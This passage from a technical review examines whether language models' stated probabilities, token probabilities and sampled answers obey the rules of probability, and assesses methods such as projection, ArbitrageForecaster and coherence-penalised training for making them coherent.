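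Keeling and Street conclude that stated confidence is an unreliable guide to credences and that it is at best unclear how to infer credences from token probabilities. They think the frequencies of sampled answers could reveal credences in principle, with a suitable temperature and sampling method, but they know of no mechanism that guarantees this. They also note that the three measures share sources of distortion, since token probabilities and sampling settings determine what the model writes and how often it writes it. Agreement among the three would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements.

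### Why comparisons disagree

Early comparisons favoured different measures. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probability large models assigned to "True" was often well calibrated when the question was suitably formatted. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chat models' stated probabilities were often better calibrated than their underlying conditional probabilities. In a study of knowledge of language, Hu and Levy (2023) found that asking a model about a sentence was no substitute for measuring the probability it assigned to the sentence. In 2024, one study favoured token probabilities for questions on less common subjects, and another favoured agreement among sampled answers over stated confidence.

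*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows how such disagreements can arise. It measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different preceding text, keeping the answer, its stated probability and its correctness fixed. Across 20 combinations of five models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and four question sets, the average token score (a geometric mean) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

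The prompt also changed how well the token score separated right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The token score's AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702, so they did better than the token score after the bare question but worse than it after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better measure clearly changed with the prompt.

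Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because, without that instruction, a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence, so the single word "Cincinnati" is an improbable reply even if the model would almost always name that city.

Stated probabilities also depended on wording. The models rated a correct answer 0.114 higher when it was in the dataset's standard form than when it was in another accepted form. On average, they rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs they gave both answers the same probability. Because the two answers can't both be right, equal probabilities are coherent only if neither is above 0.5.

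### Three measures tested against the same rules

Matta and colleagues compared all three measures. They had their main model, the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, answer each question 16 times at temperature 0.5. They recorded the probability the model stated after each answer, its token-level probability for "True", and the share of runs that gave the same answer. They used a language model to identify matching answers.

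| Test | Stated probability | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the total for rival answers and 1 | 5.06 | 0 (automatically) |
| Average gap in the product rule | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| More confidence in a two-step question than in its second step alone | 4.9% of questions | 31.0% of questions |
| Average difference between two wordings of a question | 0.025 | 0.163 |

The token-level measure had average gaps of 4.13 in the first test and 0.27 in the second.

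For each of 1,500 difficult factual questions, the first test added up the probabilities of the different answers that appeared in the 16 runs. A coherent total can't exceed 1. But this model was nearly certain of almost every answer it gave, so the total was roughly the number of different answers. If the runs produce six answers and the model gives each a probability of 1, the total is 6 and the gap is 5. Grouping mistakes can widen the gap, because counting one answer as two adds another 1 to the total. But an audit that Matta and colleagues cite found such grouping about 94% accurate, so mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

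The model gave each stated probability in the same conversation as the answer, so it had different evidence after reasoning its way to Cincinnati than after reasoning its way to Phoenix. That might excuse stated probabilities that don't sum to 1. The excuse doesn't apply to the token-level measure, where the prompt contained only the question and a proposed answer. The token-level probabilities still missed a total of 1 by 4.13 on average.

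A gap of 1, however, may not indicate incoherence. Llama-3.2-3B, one of nine further models in the study, had an average gap of exactly 1.000 and a calibration error of zero for its stated probabilities. Both figures would result if the model gave every answer a probability of 0 and was always wrong. Those probabilities are coherent, because the right answer may be one that never appeared in the 16 runs, but the test treats the sampled answers as a complete list.

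The second and third tests used two-step questions, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. The first step is to name the director, Steven Spielberg, and the second is to say where Spielberg was born. The second test applied the product rule, by which confidence in the answer to the whole question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. The third test required only that confidence in the answer to the whole question be no higher than confidence in the second step.

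The stated probabilities passed these tests so often because they were crowded near 1. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to the whole question and to each step, the product rule holds exactly and no probabilities are out of order, however inaccurate its answers are. Matta and colleagues make this point, and regard the 31% for sampling frequencies as the better evidence of incoherent beliefs.

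### How much of the 31% is chance?

With only 16 runs per question, a coherent model will often seem to break the rule. Suppose its true probability of giving its most likely answer is 0.8 for both the whole question and the second step, which the rule allows. The number of runs that give this answer then follows the same binomial distribution for both questions. The two counts are equal with probability 0.177, and otherwise either is equally likely to be higher. The count for the whole question is therefore higher, an apparent violation, with probability (1 − 0.177)/2, or about 41%.

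| Real share, whole question | Real share, second step | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 7% |

Chance alone would produce a reversal rate of 31% if three quarters of the questions were like the first row and the second step was so much easier in the rest that reversals almost never happened. We don't know the real mix, so the model may still be incoherent, but a 31% rate isn't evidence of that without a comparison with chance.

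Matta and colleagues don't make that comparison. They check six models with 4, 8 and 16 runs per question and find that the differences between paraphrases grow with more runs, from 0.438 to 0.508. They infer that the violations are not sampling noise, but this check doesn't cover the 31%. A simple control would be to ask the second-step question in two batches of 16 runs and count how often the first batch gives the higher share. Any excess over that rate would be harder to attribute to chance.

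The main model's average difference of 0.163 between paraphrases needs the same correction. Two batches of 16 runs with the same true share differ by chance, on average by about 0.14 when that share is 0.5 and by about 0.11 when it is 0.8.

The test has a second problem that unlimited runs would not fix. Suppose a model is 90% sure that George Lucas directed *Jaws*, knows that Lucas was born in Modesto, and is only 50% sure that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. It answers "Modesto" to the whole question with a confidence of about 0.9, and "Cincinnati" to the second-step question with a confidence of 0.5. The model is wrong about the film, but its credences are coherent. The test still counts a violation because it assumes the model reached its answer to the whole question through the right director.

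The product test has the same flaw. It would multiply the model's 0.1 for Spielberg by 0.5 to get 0.05, which is 0.85 below the model's actual confidence. By the law of total probability, the calculation should also include the case where the first answer is Lucas. Matta and colleagues could reduce this problem by keeping only questions where the model almost always gets the first step right.

The other models' violation rates on the third test ranged from 14% to 40%. Their standard errors imply that each rate is based on about 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models. In a related abstract, Matta and colleagues repeat the 31% figure and propose a training method that penalises such violations.

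Despite its violations, sampling frequency was the most informative of the three measures on the difficult factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two, and its calibration error was 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700. A tester who chose the measure with the lowest violation rate on the two-step questions would have picked stated probabilities, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

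### Do stated probabilities match decisions?

Another way to test a stated probability is to see whether it explains what the model does. Yamin and colleagues, who asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate sessions, derived two requirements that hold whatever value the model places on each outcome. (The figures below are from the February 2026 version of their paper.)

The first requirement is that a model's diagnoses contain no information about a patient's condition that its stated probabilities leave out. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this requirement to some extent. The researchers measured how much better they could predict the model's diagnosis if they knew the patient's true condition as well as the stated probability. The improvement was less than 1% in four combinations, but 23% for DeepSeek R1 on childhood fever.

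Rounding could produce some of this leakage. If a model writes 0.3 whether its credence is 0.27 or 0.33, its decisions may still reflect the difference. The reported number would then be imprecise, but the model's actions would hardly conflict with its beliefs.

The second requirement is that a model's decisions follow its stated probability, so that it diagnoses illness more often when that probability is higher. For the choice between "ill" and "not ill", 15 of the 16 combinations had no significant reversals. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, with reversals in half of the comparisons. Comparisons that involved the option to decline to diagnose produced more reversals, though GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had none.

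A stated probability can match a model's decisions fairly well and still depend on how the prompt is worded. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning typically moved their stated probabilities by 14 points for GPT-5 at the high setting and by 27 for Llama, whereas both models' answers varied by only 9 or 10 points when the researchers repeated the standard prompt.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number per case could explain a language model's answers to 16 different prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. In their statistical model, every answer about a case is a noisy reading of the same hidden degree of belief, and a higher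 belief makes the matching decision more likely. They estimated the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were among the better readings of the hidden number. The decisions included equivalent requests in different forms, such as:

- act if the probability is above one third;
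- act given that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm;
- take a bet on the event at odds of 2 to 1.

All three forms have the same threshold of one third, the probability at which a bet that wins $2 or loses $1 breaks even. The strongest models responded to the three forms much more consistently than the weaker ones. Some weaker models seemed to use the same hidden number for all three forms but scale it differently for each.

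This is good evidence that a capable model's stated probabilities and decisions have a common source, but weaker evidence of coherence, because none of the 16 prompts tests whether the probabilities of related events are consistent. A model that added 0.1 to every credence would be incoherent but could still do well, since its answers would rise and fall with one hidden number.

The underlying credence may also be a property of the session more than of the model. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then asked for several independent answers from that point, and found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. Sixteen separate runs may therefore sample sixteen somewhat different credences.

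### Probabilities recovered from inside the model

If the problem arises when a model puts its belief into words, reading the belief from the model's internal activations might work better. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried this on questions about dice, where the true probabilities are known. For each question, they recorded Gemma-2-9b's activations at the last token before its answer.

They trained a small network to compress this list into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. In alternate rounds, they reversed the sign of the first number, and the network had to produce the list for the opposite question, such as "rolling a number other than 5" instead of "rolling a 5". The first number therefore had to capture whatever reverses between an event and its complement. They interpreted it as log-odds, because reversing the sign of log-odds turns a probability p into 1 − p. The training used neither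 the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

On 480 new dice questions, the results were:

| Probability | Average gap between a pair's total and 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Recovered from internal activity | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Stated, then divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but the method builds in the complement rule, which is the only rule this test checks. The totals still differed slightly from 1 because the network processed each question separately. Without the sign reversal, the average gap rose to 0.346. Dividing each stated probability by the total for its pair removed the incoherence at least as well, without access to the model's internals. Neither method made the probabilities more accurate.

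Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict the true probabilities. It was almost perfect on the questions it was trained on but useless on new ones, where the sum of each pair of probabilities differed from 1 by 0.85 on average. Its near-perfect coherence on the training questions was therefore not evidence that it had found the model's beliefs. The unsupervised method did work on new questions, but its probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated ones, so it seems to have recovered much the same judgments as those in the model's written answers.

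## Attempts to make a model's probabilities coherent

Making Gemma's dice probabilities coherent did not make them more accurate. Other attempts to make models' probabilities coherent show whether this is typical, and whether imposing one rule of probability makes a model's answers obey other rules. If neither accuracy nor compliance with the other rules improves, the contradictions probably resulted from an inaccurate representation of the world, which removing them does not correct.

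### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

The simplest methods adjust a model's answers without changing the model. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to Red winning and 0.5 to Red not winning. These sum to 1.2, so subtracting 0.1 from each gives the coherent answers 0.6 and 0.4. This adjustment is called a projection, which means it replaces the original pair with the nearest coherent pair, measured by squared distance. With a longer list of mutually exclusive outcomes, projection also subtracts an equal share of the excess from each answer, but never takes an answer below zero.

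Incoherent probabilities can be made coherent in several ways, which can give different results. Suppose a model gives an 89% probability that a dam will survive a flood and a 1% probability that it will collapse. Projection adds 5 percentage points to both, so the risk of collapse becomes 6%. Dividing both by their total, as in the dice experiment, makes it 1.1%. Averaging the 11% risk implied by the first answer with the 1% given in the second, in log-odds, makes it 3.4%. All three results are coherent, but the dam's owner might act differently on each.

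Dividing a model's confidences by their total can add information if the total shows how little information the model has. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that models are suggestible about claims on which they have little information, and more so where they are less accurate. Its method asks a model for several rival answers and a separate confidence in each, then divides each confidence by the total. If the model gives Cincinnati 0.9 but also gives Phoenix 0.6 and Cleveland 0.3, its confidence in Cincinnati falls to 0.5. If it gives the two rivals 0.05 each, its confidence in Cincinnati stays at 0.9.

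Dragonevskiy applied projection to a small model's answers about 412 real-world claims. Projection raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% when claims were paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% when they were paired with the same claims in another format.

That fall can occur even when the Brier score improves. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one format and 0.25 in the other. Projection changes both to 0.40, which lowers the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72 but moves the first answer to the wrong side of 50%, where the second already was.

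### ArbitrageForecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a forecast by comparing it with the model's answers to related questions. If a user wants the chance of a Red win, the steps are:

1. A language model writes a related question, such as whether the Reds will fail to win.
2. The forecasting model answers the two questions separately, say with 0.7 and 0.5.
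3. A program bets the answers against each other and finds the coherent prices that guarantee a bettor the most profit, here about 0.604 and 0.396.
4. The system returns 0.604 for the original question.

The system's corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the forecasting model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines 0.5 and 0.6 into a forecast of about 0.55 for the question, and 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. The researchers therefore also applied the correction to already corrected forecasts, up to four levels deep. For checks on pairs of questions, each level doubles the number of forecasts, so four levels can take 16 forecasts per question.

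The tests used GPT-4o mini and covered three of the ten checks. Correcting forecasts for a check made them more consistent on that check, and more levels of correction helped further. Negation improved most, then paraphrase, then expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved both. But consistency did not reliably improve on checks the system had not corrected for, and neither did the Brier score.

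It is easy to see why the gains from enforcing coherence on negation didn't spread. GPT-4o mini's worst failures were on conditional questions, which require judging how two events are related. Combining its forecast of an event with its forecast of the negation can't provide information about that relationship.

### Why accuracy did not follow

The missing gain in accuracy is more puzzling, because every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens. But that theorem concerns the total score of a whole set, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one forecast from it. The table shows the squared errors when projection changes 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4:

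| Forecast | If the Reds win | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| "The Reds win" | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.36 |
| "The Reds don't win" | 0.25 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| Both together | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.74 → 0.72 |

As when averaging repairs nested forecasts, the total improves either way, but the first forecast alone gets worse if the Reds win.

Given a question and its negation or paraphrase, ArbitrageForecaster in effect averages two estimates of the same probability. If both estimates are too high or both are too low, the average is more accurate than the original estimate only when the original was the worse of the two. A generated negation may be more awkward than the original question, so the estimate from it could easily be the less accurate one.

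Also, the guarantee applies to the logarithmic score, while the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. ArbitrageForecaster's bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, so a guaranteed profit means a better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the dam, the logarithmic correction changes 0.89 and 0.01 to about 0.966 and 0.034. If the dam collapses, the total squared error rises from 1.77 to 1.87, so the correction can make the Brier score worse even when both answers are counted.

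Even when projection must improve the Brier score, the guaranteed gain is small. If the probabilities for two complementary answers sum to 0.9 or 1.1, projection reduces the average squared error by 0.0025, which would be hard to detect in a few hundred forecasts. If the generated question isn't an exact negation of the original, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

### Training for coherence

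Training could do more than correcting individual answers because it changes the model that produces them. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained T5 models, an early family of language models, on specially designed artificial texts. They then measured how far the models' degrees of belief broke the rules of probability and logic. The models were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent as they trained on texts they had generated themselves. This further training also seemed to help them adjust related beliefs in response to new evidence. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to models trained on web text, whose authors contradict one another.

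More recent proposals penalise incoherence directly. Andrews suggests adding such penalties to ordinary training without replacing its goals, since coherence is largely neutral between values. Matta and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model when its answers would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit. The penalty covers four templates of related questions. They report that this method produces more coherent answers than training on the Brier score, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others.

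The method that trains for coherence unsurprisingly does better on the kinds of question used in training, because the other method does not train for coherence. Its result on other kinds of question is more interesting, because it suggests that coherence can extend beyond the training questions. The abstract gives no figures and does not claim that the method makes answers more accurate.

Dragonevskiy describes in much more detail a similar scheme, Arbitra, in which a model trains against a betting opponent. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer yes-or-no questions about real facts. Four runs added a penalty equal to the best bettor's profit on pairs consisting of either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two question formats. Four control runs had no penalty.

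Dragonevskiy had inferred from the dominance theorem that the penalty would not reduce accuracy. The first experiment contradicted this prediction, and a second experiment added an accuracy term:

| Measure | Untrained | First experiment, control | First experiment, penalty | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, penalty and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
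| Profit across formats | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity (no penalty) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Correct on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Correct on chains of comparisons | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

(Negation profits are medians and the other profits are means, averaged over runs. Chains are of the form "A is larger than B, and B is larger than C".)

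The averages in the first experiment combine runs with very different results. One penalised run became coherent and stayed as accurate as the controls, while two others did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of about 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer tracked whether the claims were true.

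A model can easily avoid both penalties by answering 0.5 to everything. The probabilities of a claim and its negation then sum to 1, and two wordings of a claim get the same probability. Mohammad and Hasan make a similar point about logic problems in *Coherence Under Commitment*, where a model that never commits to a claim being proved or refuted can't contradict itself about negations.

The theorem doesn't rule out this collapse, because training can end at any coherent forecast that makes the penalty small, not just the nearest one. Dragonevskiy attributes the collapse to the lack of an accuracy term for the claims in the bets and adds one in the second experiment. This term is half the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for its negation.

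With the accuracy term, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.125 per claim. If a model can distinguish true claims from false ones with 80% accuracy, answering 0.8 or 0.2 reduces the average loss to 0.08. If it can do no better than chance, 0.5 is still the best answer, which is why Dragonevskiy left claims about invented people and objects out of the term.

In the second experiment, eight of ten runs met the preset standard for avoiding collapse. Coherence improved greatly, but the penalised runs were about as accurate as the controls. The small differences in accuracy in the table are within the variation between runs.

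Some of that coherence came from the accuracy term. On its own, it cut the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, because it trains the model to answer both claims and their negations correctly. It did not reduce the profit on conflicts between formats, which was 0.137, so all of the improvement there came from the betting penalty.

Coherence also improved slightly on transitivity, a rule without a penalty. Dragonevskiy had expected training on pairs of claims to leave three-claim patterns unchanged, but profit on it fell from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015. The untrained model had very little incoherence to remove, so the more notable effect is that the penalty prevented the rise to 0.020 seen in the controls. For conjunctions in the first experiment, profit ended at 0.069 in the penalised runs, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.070, but rose to 0.118 in the controls.

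The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini and mostly carried over to a negation phrase not used in training. On that phrase, the profit was 0.005 for the penalised runs and 0.126 for the controls. The method was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs collapsed. Four later runs with adjusted settings did not collapse.

A model trained against a fixed list of bets may learn the list. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better, and suggests using an opponent that looks for checks the model is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version, a small network that divided its stake between four real opportunities and four decoys but was not told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the real ones, up from about half, and training against it worked about as well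 as training against the perfect bettor. All these results come from one author's experiments on models of at most 7 billion parameters, using claims built from templates, and no outside experts have reviewed them.

### Coherent components that disagree

When several models share a task, the whole system can be incoherent even if each model is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) considers systems that send different parts of a question to different components. If one component assigns a probability of 0.6 to a Republican win and another assigns 0.6 to a Democratic win, the probabilities sum to 1.2, so the system is incoherent although neither component is inconsistent on its own.

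This can happen even if every component would answer the whole question coherently. Suppose one model gives the two parties probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A system that takes the first party's probability from the first model and the second party's from the second ends up with 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging the models would give 0.5 and 0.5. An average of coherent forecasts is always coherent, but averaging requires every model to answer every question. Kotawala proves that taking each answer from a single component guarantees coherence only if no logical relation links questions that belong to different components.

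Kotawala makes the combined answers coherent by projecting them. In one test, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest IPO of a US AI start-up in 2026. Their answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50. Projection subtracts about 0.374 from each, leaving roughly 0.02, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34. The result is coherent, but the lowest estimate falls almost to zero, even though the model that gave it may have been the only one to allow properly for the other sectors.

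The main experiment used questions from the ten checks and from Polymarket, a prediction market. Kotawala first made each model's answers to a set of questions coherent, then took the answer to each question from one of four models at random. Any incoherence in the resulting set therefore came from combining the models.

| Relation | Sets left incoherent | Brier score before projection | After |
|---|---|---|---|
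| Exclusive outcomes | 94% | 0.1864 | 0.1817 |
| Event and negation | 66% | 0.2301 | 0.2165 |
| "A or B" | 43% | 0.2557 | 0.2584 |
| "A and B" | 33% | 0.2186 | 0.2110 |

(The Brier scores cover only sets with known outcomes.)

In this experiment, making the answers coherent improved accuracy for three of the four relations. Unlike the tests of ArbitrageForecaster, it scored every answer in a set and used the projection that matches the Brier score. Under these conditions, the projection is guaranteed to improve the score whenever the recorded outcomes follow the rule, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The score for "A or B" got worse, so some recorded outcomes must break the rule, for example by counting A as true and "A or B" as false. Kotawala also attributes the worse score to such errors.

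Other methods improved single models' answers more than projection did. Projection lowered the average Brier score from 0.220 to 0.208. Platt scaling, which uses past outcomes to correct over- or underconfidence, lowered it to 0.185, or to 0.182 when combined with projection. Asking the related questions together lowered it to 0.153. Since projection also makes the answers coherent but improved the score much less, most of the gain from asking the questions together probably comes from something else, such as the extra information in the related questions.

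A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average distance from coherence on exclusive outcomes from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the sets were still incoherent. For a list of four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 means that the probabilities add up to about 0.14 more or less than 1. Disagreement between different models explains only part of the incoherence, since four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 still produced 22% to 60% of the distance found with four different models.

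Kotawala also tried to reduce incoherence with language models instead of projection. Giving each component web search results slightly increased the average distance from coherence. Telling the components about the full list of outcomes helped, but 53% of lists stayed more than 0.05 from coherence. A model that combined the components' answers reduced the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028, but made 7 in 100 lists worse. A frontier reasoning model that could question the components repeatedly eliminated incoherence in all 200 tests, but used about 6.7 calls per outcome, compared with one for projection.

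The benefit of projection depends on how someone uses the forecasts. Kotawala simulated bettors who divided their money among outcomes in proportion to the system's probabilities, and projection raised their typical payoff by about 18%. The gain was less than 1% for bettors whose betting rules already corrected the incoherence.

Most of these tests simulate how a system might divide up questions, and all of them supply the relations between the questions to the program that applies the projection. In a working system, those relations may be hard to find in long exchanges between components. Before applying the projection, someone would have to notice, for example, that two components had been forecasting the same election.
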